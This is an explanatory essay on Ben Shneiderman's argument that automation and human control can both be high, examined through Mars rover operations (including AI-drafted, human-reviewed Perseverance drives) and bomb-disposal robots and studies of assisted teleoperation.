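# Mars rovers and bomb-disposal robots in Ben Shneiderman's case for human-controlled automation

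## Shneiderman's argument that automation and human control can both be high

In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a machine can do a great deal by itself and still remain firmly under human control. Automation here means the part of a task that a machine carries out without a person directing each step. Human control means people's ability to set the machine's goals, foresee what it will do, and stop or correct it. Both Mars rovers and bomb-disposal robots appear in the book. People operate them from a distance where it is too remote or dangerous for a person to go. Rovers support the argument better, because they do much of their work automatically, while a typical bomb-disposal robot does little until its operator moves a control.

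In 1982, Shneiderman, a professor emeritus at the University of Maryland, co-founded what is now the main conference on human-computer interaction, according to a 2020 New York Times profile that the NZ Herald reprinted. He also coined the term "direct manipulation" for moving objects on a screen with a mouse or a finger, and in his writing on AI he likewise favors tools that users can inspect and control.

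### The ten levels of automation

The scale that Shneiderman opposes comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, by the MIT engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Most people know its ten levels from a summary that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help and the person makes every decision. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. At level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

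In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out his alternative, Shneiderman (2020) objects that the list has only one dimension, so each increase in automation gives up some human control. The Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars also have only one dimension. He admits that his own textbook had repeated the idea of this trade-off. In the slides *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) dates the textbook's phrase, "balancing automation & human control", to its first edition in 1986.

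Sheridan and Verplank, though, were writing about undersea vehicles that people control remotely, and mainly about the arms and sensors these vehicles use to find, recover and handle objects. Their report focuses particularly on supervisory control. In manual control, a person directs the machine's movements continuously, for example with a joystick. In supervisory control, a person gives instructions from time to time, the machine carries them out, and the person checks the result. An operator might store a sequence of commands for unscrewing a nut, start it with a button, and take hold of the joystick again if the arm slips.

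The scale came out of work on teleoperators, the kind of machine Shneiderman later cites against it. The engineers who drew it up already had in mind a person who stays in command of a partly automatic vehicle, so his complaint applies more to later readers of the scale than to its makers. Shneiderman himself quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

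The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses the levels despite the criticism, and defines a level of automation as the amount of control or authority that an AI system has "for a given task or function". That qualification matters because authority over one decision at one moment is close to zero-sum, since the person can't be the one who decides which way to steer if the computer has already decided. This is much less obviously true of a whole machine, which makes many decisions of very different sizes.

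### The two-axis framework

Shneiderman's alternative is a square chart on which he rates automation and human control separately. Automation runs from low on the left to high on the right, and human control runs from low at the bottom to high at the top. He illustrates the quadrants with four designs for one device, a pump that gives pain medicine to patients after surgery or in a hospice.

In the lower left quadrant, where automation and human control are both low, the pump is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines also belong in this quadrant.

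In the lower right quadrant, with high automation and low control, the machine sets the dose. It can vary the amount with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, although the sensors cannot measure the patient's pain. Shneiderman accepts this quadrant for well-understood tasks, such as a car's automatic transmission. He also accepts low human control in a part of the quadrant he labels rapid action, which includes airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons. These have to act before anyone could intervene, so he asks instead for very careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once the device is in wide use.

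In the upper left, where control is high and automation is low, the patient squeezes a trigger to decide when the medicine comes and how much. Even this design needs a guard against overdose, so the pump locks for six to ten minutes after each dose and caps the total over one to four hours. The upper left also contains the other region that Shneiderman exempts, which he calls human mastery. People ride bicycles, play the piano and bake because they enjoy it and want to get better, and having a machine take over would defeat the purpose.

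Shneiderman usually aims for the upper right of his graph, where automation and human control are both high, especially for complex tasks that people understand poorly. In his example of a pump that delivers medicine, the patient still has a trigger, but sensors and machine learning pick a dose for the patient and the disease. The pump displays the reason when it limits the medicine. Staff in a hospital control center watch hundreds of pumps at once, deal with power failures, review the records, and collect data for the next model.

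In the simpler of the two upper designs, the patient sets the dose within limits, while in the advanced pump the machine sets it. The patient therefore has less say over the dose, and human control stays high only if it also includes the patient's understanding of the pump and the powers of the staff in the control center. The advanced pump may well be better, but some of the control has moved from the patient to the staff, which a single vertical axis cannot show.

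Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His main case of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software depended on one sensor. The designers believed that the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people, as Shneiderman (2022) recalls in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that the machine could have prevented. To prevent such mistakes, he recommends interlocks, which block an action in unsafe conditions. For example, a pilot can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test.

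### What the book says about the two machines

The rovers and the bomb-disposal devices both appear in chapter 14, "Teammates and tele-bots". "Tele-bot" is Shneiderman's word for a device that people control, often from a distance, and he contrasts it with the popular idea of the robot as a teammate.

Shneiderman discusses the rovers twice in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from that chapter. He first says that they "are not teammates" and praises the way they combine human tele-operation with a high level of automatic operation. He later explains that they have sensors to detect obstacles and precipices and can move independently to avoid them, while dozens of operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory control their various systems. He calls this an excellent example of "combining high levels of human control and high levels of automation", which places the rovers in the upper right of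 his chart.

Shneiderman mentions bomb-disposal devices only in passing, when he criticizes the teammate metaphor for leading designers to build humanlike machines. He says that better designs exist for rescue robots, bomb-disposal devices and pipe inspectors, in many cases vehicles on four wheels or treads, "usually tele-operated by a human controller". He does not say how much such a vehicle does automatically, and he does not offer it as a case of high automation. A joystick-driven bomb-disposal robot would presumably go in the upper left, the quadrant for high human control and low automation. The piano is there too, although people play it for the pleasure of mastering it, which is not why they use bomb-disposal robots.

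The term "tele-operated" covers both manual control, in which an operator steers a robot's every movement, and supervisory control, in which operators send a rover instructions and wait. Only the rover supports the claim that human control survives high automation. The bomb-disposal robot supports a more modest point, that a useful robot need not look or behave like a person.

According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review*, Shneiderman recommends control centers in Chapter 15, as well as audit trails that let people reconstruct what an automated system did. In Chapter 16, he returns to the case against humanlike robots. Shneiderman seems to admire the rovers most for their control rooms. In the magazine essay *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) lists these rooms among the "compelling prototypes" for more advanced applications, along with hospital monitoring displays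 and financial traders' terminals.

### Why tele-bots and not teammates

Of Shneiderman's three reasons for the preference, he relies most on responsibility. He argues that computers are never legally or morally liable or accountable, and he expects that to stay true. Neil Armstrong had ample automation when he landed on the Moon, but he was in charge, and the Lunar Module was not his partner. Shneiderman approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", because the change makes clear who is responsible for them. In the magazine essay, he concludes that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, "because they, not the machines, are responsible".

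This is a good reason to want human control, but it does not show that anyone has it. A company can be liable for a machine that none of its staff could have stopped, and the pilots of the 737 MAX planes that crashed were legally in command even though they could not control them.

His next reason is that computers have distinctive capabilities, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors, which designers waste by making computers imitate people. He tells of a team whose rescue robot sent its operators text descriptions of what its camera picked up, when a photo or video would have given them more detail faster. His last reason is human creativity. Shneiderman writes that people make the discoveries and sign the scientific papers, and that they repair and extend their tools in ways the makers did not plan. This reason has probably weakened the most of the three since he wrote, because it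 depends on what computers could do at the time. Responsibility depends instead on laws and institutions, which a more capable machine does not by itself change.

### Whether the two axes are independent

Shneiderman's framework depends on the claim that automation can increase without reducing human control, and whether this is true depends on what "control" means. If it meant the share of the steps that a person performs, a machine that performed a fraction *a* of them would leave 1 − *a* for the person. Every possible design would then fall on the diagonal from the upper left of the chart to the lower right, and none could reach the upper-right corner, where automation and control are both high.

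Shneiderman's argument depends on a wider meaning of control, which his examples illustrate. An elevator passenger does almost none of the work but chooses the floor, sees a lit button confirm the choice, and can follow the car's progress on a display. Firefighters can override the automatic system. For Shneiderman, people have control when they can state what they want, follow what the machine is doing and change it. This is close to the definition of human control given at the start, and it allows systems to occupy the upper-right corner, where automation and human control are both high.

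Under the wider meaning, a machine's place on the chart is a matter of judgment, because nobody can determine it by counting. For example, one passage of the 2020 paper uses elevator shafts to illustrate tasks that can pass to greater computer control, while another presents the elevator as a model of high human control together with high automation. Shneiderman concedes the general point near the end of the paper, where he calls for "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy" and leaves them to future research.

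Two years later, in a 2022 essay, Shneiderman explained more definitely how both can be high. One of the four types of control he describes is "time frames of control", in which the machine handles moment-to-moment decisions and people make decisions over longer periods. A thermostat runs the heating minute by minute, while the residents choose the temperature for the day and switch from heating to cooling in summer. Shneiderman applies the idea directly to the rovers. They steer around obstacles and point their own antennas and solar panels, while controllers on the ground choose the destinations, deal with equipment failures and take up unexpected opportunities. Because the machine and the people handle different decisions, giving more control to one need not take it from the other.

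This seems right as far as it goes, but it works best when the machine cannot do much lasting damage within the time frame it controls. A thermostat that misjudges one minute does little harm, and the residents can correct it in the next. Shneiderman's other illustration is an aircraft, where automatic systems work in milliseconds, pilots decide by the minute, ground staff by the hour and maintenance managers by the week. The 737 MAX had people at all of those levels, but control within minutes failed, and the managers' authority over next week's maintenance could not make up for that.

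*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control from oversight. In the paper, control requires both observation and the ability to act directly, while oversight relies on indirect observation and may or may not lead to an intervention. People who make only the long-term decisions have control over the goals but something closer to oversight of the moment-to-moment choices. The rover's operators are in that position during a drive, while the operator of a bomb-disposal robot under manual control can act directly on each movement.

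Other specialists had mixed views of the chart. Missy Cummings, who then directed Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, told The New York Times that it was not a fresh perspective. She said that the degree of collaboration between people and machines should depend on uncertainty and the seriousness of the outcome, citing nuclear reactors, where humans are often too slow to push in the control rods. The example does little to weaken Shneiderman's argument, because he also makes an exception for control rods, according to the NZ Herald reprint. Her point about novelty is stronger, because the 1978 report already covered supervisory control. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, broadly agreed with Shneiderman and saw some imperfections, but knew of nothing better.

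A more serious difficulty comes from research on how automation affects the people who monitor it. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Mica Endsley (2017) drew on several decades of this research to describe an "automation conundrum": as designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley lists several contributing factors. Vigilance and trust affect how closely operators monitor the system. The information they receive also changes, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and they process it passively instead of actively.

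If Endsley is right, automation and human control can be separate in meaning and still be linked in practice. Human control includes the ability to correct a machine. Good automation makes people more likely to lose track of what the machine is doing, and then they cannot correct it. A machine can still have high levels of both, but human control may decline as the automation improves, even if the buttons and displays stay the same. The problem should be mild for a bomb-disposal robot under manual control, because its operator has to pay attention to move it at all. The rover is more exposed to it, and how much this matters depends on how its operators plan and check its work.

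In 2020, Shneiderman cited Endsley's conundrum as an argument against autonomy. He reads such critics as sharing the point that people must work harder to monitor a machine when they are unsure what it will do. Endsley's finding is harder to reconcile with his own position than that point is, because it concerns machines that have become reliable, and reliability is his first requirement for a design in the upper right, where automation and human control are both high.

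Shneiderman acknowledges, among the "difficult questions" in his 2020 paper, that people may lose skills they need when automation fails and may struggle to stay vigilant when they have less to do. In his 2022 essay, he again warns that fatigue, distraction and complacency can reduce vigilance where lives depend on it. He suggests that AI could help by engaging and alerting operators and giving them immediate feedback on their performance, but this would add another layer of automation, and he cites no trial of it. He makes no similar proposal in the essay for preventing the loss of skills.

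## How operators and onboard software share control of a Mars rover

Perseverance, the car-sized rover that NASA landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, does most of its own steering. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that its navigation software, AutoNav, evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometers the rover drove in its first Mars year. The software on Opportunity, an earlier rover, evaluated only 2.4 kilometers in 14 years. People at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) decide where Perseverance goes, but they cannot steer it from moment to moment.

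Mars is too far away for an operator to steer a rover in real time. Its average distance from Earth is about 225 million kilometers, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. In December 2025, when the planets were farther apart, it took about 20. If an operator had seen a rock in a picture that December and told Perseverance to stop, the command would have arrived about 40 minutes after the rover took the picture. At its top speed of 4.2 centimeters per second, the rover would have traveled about 100 meters in that time. Operators can control bomb-disposal robots manually because they have no such delay.

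Contact with Mars is also intermittent, and the rover generally has to stand still to communicate. Its operators therefore use supervisory control, sending at least a day's instructions at a time.

### One planning cycle

The cycle starts when JPL receives data on the path the rover took in its last drive, its final position, and pictures of the ground around it. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe how the team worked during a five-kilometer dash to an ancient river delta in March and April 2022. At the start of each shift, an analyst checked whether a fault had cut the drive short, whether all the wheels were on the ground, and whether the pictures showed any hazard near the rover. The analyst then gave a "Go" or "No-Go" for more driving. The only No-Go of the campaign came after a bug reset the rover's software mid-drive.

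Scientists and engineers choose the day's goals within a longer route that they have already drawn on images from orbit. For the dash to the delta, the direct route was 2.4 kilometers through sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where they expected many days of less than 50 meters. They chose a 4.8-kilometer detour to suit the software, because AutoNav had already driven successfully on that kind of ground and could cover 200 to 250 meters a day on it.

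Engineers called rover planners then work out the drive. They typically plot up to 30 meters themselves, over ground that the latest pictures show well, then switch on AutoNav and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 to 120 meters apart. They also mark keep-out zones. NASA explains that AutoNav recognizes large rocks and steep slopes by their shape but does not detect sand, so the planners have to mark it. They do all this on a three-dimensional map, dragging waypoints while a program rewrites the commands to match. On earlier rovers, people had to create and maintain the commands directly.

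Next, the planners simulate the plan by running the rover's actual flight code on a computer at JPL. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, counted about 60 simulations per planning day, averaging 20 seconds each. The planners also set limits for the drive, such as how far the rover may tilt, how much its wheels may slip, and when it must stop. JPL then sends the plan through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system for communicating with distant spacecraft.

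On Mars, the rover photographs the terrain with a pair of cameras, builds a height map, and picks a path around anything that looks unsafe. It also compares successive pictures to measure how far it has actually moved and detect any slip. While the rover drives, its software checks for dozens of faults eight times a second.

Most AutoNav drives end because the allotted time runs out. Others end because the software finds no safe path or the rover exceeds a limit, and a fault then blocks further driving until a command clears it. During the 2022 dash, one route led between two craters that the planners had marked as keep-out zones. By then the rover had driven 470 meters on that plan, and its position estimate was too uncertain to guarantee that it would stay out of both zones. It stopped, as the planners had predicted it might.

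A later stop shows more clearly how people and software share the work. People set the limits on wheel slip and decided when to relax them, and the software enforced them. Twenty meters into a planned 200-meter drive, the rover halted on a sand ripple because its wheels were slipping by 65.5%, above the planners' limit of 60%. The planners studied the data, raised the limit to 90% and tried again, but a separate limit on average slip stopped the rover. They loosened that limit too, and the rover crossed the ripple on the third attempt.

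After a drive, planners can also examine why the software chose one path over another. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool for this, which draws the paths the software considered from moment to moment.

The resulting division of labor resembles Shneiderman's time frames of control:

| Time scale | Who or what decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Onboard software | Whether a fault requires a stop |
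| Seconds to minutes | Onboard software | How to get around a rock, and whether there is a safe path at all |
| One to three Martian days | Analysts and rover planners | Whether to drive, the waypoints, the keep-out zones and the safety limits |
| Weeks to months | Scientists and route planners | Which places to study and the general route |
| Years | NASA and the project's managers | How long the mission lasts and what new software the rover gets |

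Endsley worries that operators lose track of a reliable machine and cannot take over in time. This is less pressing for a rover than for an aircraft, because nobody at JPL watches a drive live or has to react to trouble within seconds. The rover stops when something goes wrong, and operators have hours or days to find out why.

Operators have also kept the skill to plan drives themselves, at least so far. In March 2024, Perseverance entered terrain where AutoNav, with its cautious settings, often could not find a path. For two months, operators planned each drive only as far as they could safely see, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*. The rover kept moving, but those drives averaged 43 meters, compared with 130 meters for AutoNav drives over the mission.

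### How much of the driving is automatic

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had driven 45.22 kilometers. It used AutoNav to assess the terrain for more than 90% of that distance, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

The 90% figure, as Verma and colleagues define it in their 2025 paper, includes drives in which the software maps the terrain but the rover follows a path sent from Earth. These drives made up about 15% of the distance up to September 2024. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance for each driving mode up to December 2025. The mode in which the rover steers around obstacles by itself accounts for 75%, which is a better measure of automation. That share is still very high compared with earlier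 NASA rovers, which used autonomous navigation for about 7% of their driving, and with a bomb-disposal robot under manual control, for which the share would be close to zero.

Perseverance made the longest drive in a single Martian day on June 19, 2025, covering 411.7 meters in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). It averaged around 94 meters an hour.

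In April 2022, the rover drove 699.9 meters over three Martian days, and nobody reviewed its progress between one day and the next. Rankin and colleagues explain that data from each drive arrived too late for the planning shift on Earth. The planners therefore sent the previous day's commands again with more waypoints added at the end, and the rover resumed at whichever leg it had reached. It might have been at the start, at the goal or well off the route. The planners still set the goal and the limits, but they could foresee little of what the rover would do.

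The rover's error about its own position grows as it drives, so after several days people had to stop it and find its place on the orbital map by hand. In February 2026, Perseverance located itself on Mars by comparing its pictures with a stored map. After one failed attempt, two further runs gave the same position, and the software accepted it. People had supplied the map and decided how closely the runs must agree.

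The team is still large despite this automation. The robotics group had about 50 members in 2022, many of them part-time, and has since had up to 60. Separate teams look after the science, the instruments and the data systems. AutoNav helps these people drive the rover farther, but it is far from letting one person run many rovers.

### The drives that Claude planned

For 28 years, people had planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers. On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance instead followed waypoints from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

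JPL's engineers set the task and gathered the material. Claude analyzed high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Anthropic's account, adds that the engineers gave it data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path in ten-meter segments. It critiqued and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

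JPL says Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says it had not seen the pictures taken from ground level. Those pictures showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic describes the changes as minor, but drivers did make them, so JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can only apply to the draft.

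The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. On every planning day, the team loads several hundred thousand values describing the rover's current settings and condition into the simulator, which then runs the flight code on the proposed commands. The 500,000 variables were probably much the same kinds of values. The test confirmed that the commands were compatible with the flight software and showed where they were expected to take the rover and which mapped hazards lay along the way, but it could not show whether the ground would hold.

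People chose the task and the model's inputs, reviewed and altered the result, and sent the commands. Once the rover was moving, AutoNav found the way from one waypoint to the next. Claude automated part of the daily planning, which people do in Shneiderman's account of the rovers. For that part, human control depended on how well the engineers reviewed a plan they had not drawn up.

The engineers reviewed these two plans closely, but it is harder to know how closely they would review the two-hundredth. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, and it suggests using the saved time for more drives. That would leave less human attention for each plan, and reviewers who have seen a long run of good plans may stop looking hard for a bad one. Endsley's problem matters little while the rover drives, but it could recur when engineers review the plans.

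### What careful planning cannot prevent

In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. People had planned its drives in the same careful way, and it was moving slowly and could have stopped at any point. This didn't help because the pictures did not reveal the danger in the soil in time. Once a rover's wheels start to sink, stopping may only leave it stuck.

Perseverance's planners have had milder versions of the same problem. On the way out of Jezero Crater, they chose a slope that looked harmless, much like ground Perseverance and its sister rover Curiosity had crossed before, but it was far looser than they expected. Repeated drives ended in faults until they found firmer ground on one side, where rocks were poking through. At another spot, the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they wanted to reach, as Maimone and colleagues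 report.

AutoNav has the same limitation. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that the shape of the terrain does not capture wheel slip or how far the soil gives way. It proposes adding a learned estimate of how easily a rover can cross a patch of ground to the existing navigation. This might help, but for now people and software can make the same mistake about a patch of sand, so a second check by either offers less protection than it seems to.

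### Whether "control" describes what the teams do

Work by two researchers who closely studied the Spirit and Opportunity teams suggests that the word "control" is a little too simple. One of them, William Clancey, a computer scientist who worked at NASA, objects in *Working on Mars* (2012) to calling the rovers "robotic geologists". He argues that the scientists do the geology, with the rover as their instrument. This supports Shneiderman's case against calling robots teammates.

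In *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015), the sociologist Janet Vertesi describes a team that works by consensus. Scientists and engineers with different priorities talk until they can all accept a plan. They also learn to see from the rover's position, and may turn their own bodies to work out what its cameras or arm could do.

The team as a whole controls a Mars rover, in the sense that it sets goals, anticipates the machine's behavior and corrects it. No single person has this control, and a scientist who asks for the rover to examine a rock may not get it. Team members also have to talk a lot to share control this way.

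Clancey and Vertesi both studied rovers that did little of their own navigation. Perseverance crosses much more ground that nobody has examined up close, and its team usually requests only every fifth pair of the pictures it takes while driving. So its planners may have a weaker feel for the rover's surroundings than the people Clancey and Vertesi observed.

### Why the combination works on Mars

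Perseverance is slow enough that, even at top speed, it moves only about half a centimeter between rounds of fault checks, so the software usually has time to stop before a small problem grows. Stopping is also safe in most cases, because the rover has no traffic behind it and no passengers, and it can sit still for days while people decide what to do. When a condition arises that the software was not built to handle, the rover ends its current activity and restarts in a safe mode. After the bug in 2022, it did not drive for four days, and the mission lost little except time. This approach works only if the rover stops before it gets stuck, as Spirit's case shows.

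Perseverance accepts only the commands in its flight software's dictionary, and engineers can run them on the same code in advance. They also test the software by feeding random sequences of commands to the simulator, which Verma and colleagues credit with finding tens of fatal bugs. Claude could propose a poor route, but its plan also had to reach the rover as a list of driving commands that the engineers could inspect and simulate.

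Each rover also has dozens of trained specialists, who can spend a working day on a drive of a few hundred meters. A much smaller team would have the same buttons and displays, but fewer people to ask why a wheel slipped.

Finally, the rover has no adversary moving rocks into its path or putting misleading pictures in front of its cameras. The planners misjudged the loose slope on the crater rim, but it did not change in response to what they tried next, and they could work out a way around it.

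## How bomb-disposal robots are controlled

A bomb-disposal robot usually works within a few hundred meters of its operator, so it responds to the controls almost at once. But unlike a Mars rover, it often faces an adversary. Carpenter (2013), who interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel for *The Quiet Professional*, writes that insurgents often watch a team at work. They may set off the bomb when it will do the most harm, or use it to lure the team within range of snipers. A bomb squad therefore seldom has the days that JPL can take to work out what went wrong.

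### A typical mission

The TALON, which runs on tracks and weighs about 52 kilograms, is typical of the robots that bomb squads use. Army Technology reports that customers have received more than 4,000 TALONs since 2000, and that an operator can control the robot by radio from up to 800 meters away. The robot can also trail a fiber-optic cable. The operator drives by watching video from the robot's cameras, using a screen and joysticks in a briefcase-sized case.

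Technicians send the robot in first to inspect the device. The US Office of Justice Programs points out that the robot's pictures help them choose tools and procedures before anyone approaches, so it is useful even when it cannot disable the bomb. A TALON can also carry a portable X-ray unit, according to Army Technology's *TALON tracked military robot*. In a military team, members give their opinions during the mission, and the team leader decides what to do.

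The operator often drags the device away from people or fires a disruptor, a tool that breaks up a bomb with a projectile or a jet of fluid before it can go off. Taking the bomb apart would preserve more evidence, but it needs more dexterity than most of these robots have. According to a Breaking Defense article about the T7, a newer robot whose controls give the operator a sense of touch, choosing which wire to cut was not an option with the robots then in use. DSIAC's *Two Arms are Better Than One* explains that one-armed robots also struggle to unscrew a bottle cap or unzip a backpack. When the robot can't do the job, a technician may have to walk up to the bomb in a blast suit that weighs nearly 100 pounds.

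The arm is hard to use because the operator moves each joint separately. To push the gripper straight forward, the operator has to work out how far to drop the shoulder and open the elbow. The TALON's standard arm cannot swing sideways, so the operator turns the whole robot to aim it. Pomranky, Cosenzo and colleagues add in *Experimental Evaluation of Computer-Aided Tele-operation* (2010) that operators usually feel and hear nothing from the robot. The video gives them a poor sense of depth, and they judge distance partly from shadows.

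Very little of this is automatic. The robot's electronics turn joystick movements into motor movements, while the person chooses the route, steers, places the arm and closes the gripper. In 2016, Chiou, Stolkin and colleagues wrote that robots for bomb disposal and other hazardous work still relied mostly on direct remote operation, through interfaces that had changed little in 30 years. Their reason was that autonomous methods were not robust enough for messy, unpredictable places. Engineers have automated some of the driving, at least as an add-on. With the National Robotics Engineering Center's *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, the operator clicks on a target, and the robot plans a route and drives there. The operator can take over at any point.

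### High control, with some qualifications

A person directs nearly every movement of the standard bomb-disposal robot, so it belongs in the upper left of Shneiderman's chart, where human control is high and automation is low. The robot alone is therefore not evidence that people can keep control when automation is high. A driving aid would move it somewhat to the right.

The robot may also be under less human control than it seems. An operator who moves the elbow joint while watching a flat image may not foresee what the gripper will touch. Rea and Seo report in *Still Not Solved* (2022) that even experts struggle to avoid basic collisions, and that a single robot can need several specialized operators. They trace the difficulty to the attention operators need both to understand the robot's surroundings through its sensors and to work out which commands will produce the right movement. Adding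 cameras does not always help, because people can only take in so much at once.

Partial automation can relieve some of this burden, but Rea and Seo note that an operator who turns to something else while the robot carries out a command has to rebuild their understanding of the scene afterward. They add that if the robot starts moving by itself, the operator may not know whether a command or the software caused the movement.

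Manual control also depends on practice. More than 250 bomb technicians have used robot tests from NIST, the US standards institute, which calls the operators' skills "very perishable". Technicians can lose skill between missions even without automation, which Shneiderman worries will erode people's skills.

### Experiments with assisted control

The best reply on Shneiderman's behalf is that automating small motions can improve a person's command of the arm. Pomranky and colleagues tested this for the US Army with 12 civilians aged 18 to 25. The participants used the arm of an upgraded TALON to touch 20 targets, which appeared one after another on a board. A tarp hid the robot from them, so they had to rely on its cameras. Each person completed two trials with each of three control methods:

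| Method | What the person did | Time per target | Contacts outside the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint by joint | Moved each joint with a joystick | Baseline | Baseline |
| Fly-To | Steered the tip of the arm with a joystick, while software coordinated the joints | 35% less | 80% fewer |
| Point and Click | Selected a point on the video, and the arm moved to that general area | 35% more | 43% fewer |

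The results depended more on which part of the task the software took over than on how much of it. Fly-To handled the geometry while the person steered throughout. People got the arm to the right place faster and touched the wrong place less often, so more automation seems to have given them more control here. Point and Click automated more of the movement but made people slower, presumably because it only got the arm near the target and they had to finish the movement themselves.

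The same people also drove the robot along a painted line and through 16 obstacles. They drove fastest and had the fewest collisions on the obstacle course with a camera raised above and behind the robot, although the camera automated none of the driving. A display that projected the robot's path onto the video worked best for following the line. Letting the robot drive itself between waypoints was not the best method for either task.

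Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, recruited 12 experts. Six knew bomb disposal, including three professional technicians, and the other six had operated MIT's robot in a disaster-response competition. All 12 used a two-armed robot to put a cylinder in a container, pull a cylinder out of a box while holding the box still, and open a cabinet to press a button inside. Each expert did every task twice under each of four conditions, for a total of 288 runs.

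In two of the conditions, the operator moved a small replica of the robot's arms and the robot copied the movement. One of these added a 3D view of the scene, which made people slower without significantly improving their accuracy, much as Rea and Seo would expect. In another condition, the operator set a goal position for the robot's hands on a screen and the software planned how to reach it. In the most automated condition, the software also proposed the goal. The operator watched an animation of the proposed movement, then either approved it or rejected it and took over.

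With these proposals, the experts took about as long as they did with the replica arms, but they bumped into the target object less often and reported a lower workload. The operator could see each arm movement before it happened, as JPL's rover planners can in their simulations, though only one movement at a time. This supports the idea that automation can add to human control better than the speed results do, because it directly concerns whether people can foresee what the machine will do.

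The slowest of the four conditions was the one in which people set the goal and the software planned the movement. The bomb-disposal group did worse with it than the other experts. Point and Click, which divided the work similarly, had also been the slowest method in the Army's test. Picking a destination on a screen may be awkward enough to cancel out the time the planning saves.

The comparison was fairly demanding because it tested the software against a replica arm, which is easier to use with a complex robot than the switches and joysticks common in the field. But the software had been trained on all three tasks in advance. A bomb maker has every reason to build a device the software has not been trained on, and the operator would then have to return to the slower method.

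More recent AI models may need less preparation of this kind. *SAPS* (2026) describes a way to combine a person's commands with those of a pretrained AI model that controls a robot. Thirteen people tried it on a real robot, on tasks unrelated to bombs. They succeeded more often than with remote control alone or than the model did by itself, although they intervened less than half the time. The advantage over remote control was weaker in simulation, where only one of the three ways of combining the commands was clearly better.

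### Recent trials

Early in 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) held a four-day trial of bomb-disposal robots. One of them, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, carried a disruptor, according to Soldier's *Dogs of war*. IET's *MOD successfully trials robot dogs for bomb disposal* reports that the robot dog opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected improvised bombs and fired disruptors at them. Walking requires a good deal of automation because an operator could not control the placement of all four feet on a staircase with a joystick.

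The trial also included drones that used AI to detect threats and people. The official announcement, *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (ASDNews, 2025), lists as one benefit that robots can do more tasks "remotely", so fewer people have to go near a bomb. This claim is more about distance than autonomy, and a person presumably still decided when to fire. A Dstl event that February also featured a two-armed attachment for the T7, which Mackenzie (2025), in *Robotic Dual-Arm System Showcased for EOD at UK MoD Event*, describes as a gain in dexterity and precision. A second arm can let an operator do more by remote control without handing any decisions to software.

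A later Dstl trial automated part of the search but left disposal to human experts. Over several weeks, small drones flew over dozens of replica mines and other munitions at an army base in Essex, according to the UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*. Operators used AI tools to find and identify the munitions in the drones' data, and the team showed that it could quickly retrain the AI models to recognize new types.

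An operator can see an automated arm going wrong and stop it, but a mine that the search software misses may go unnoticed. Whether people keep control of the search depends on how much of the raw data they still look at and how often the software is wrong. Further trials are due before the army buys a system for soldiers to use.

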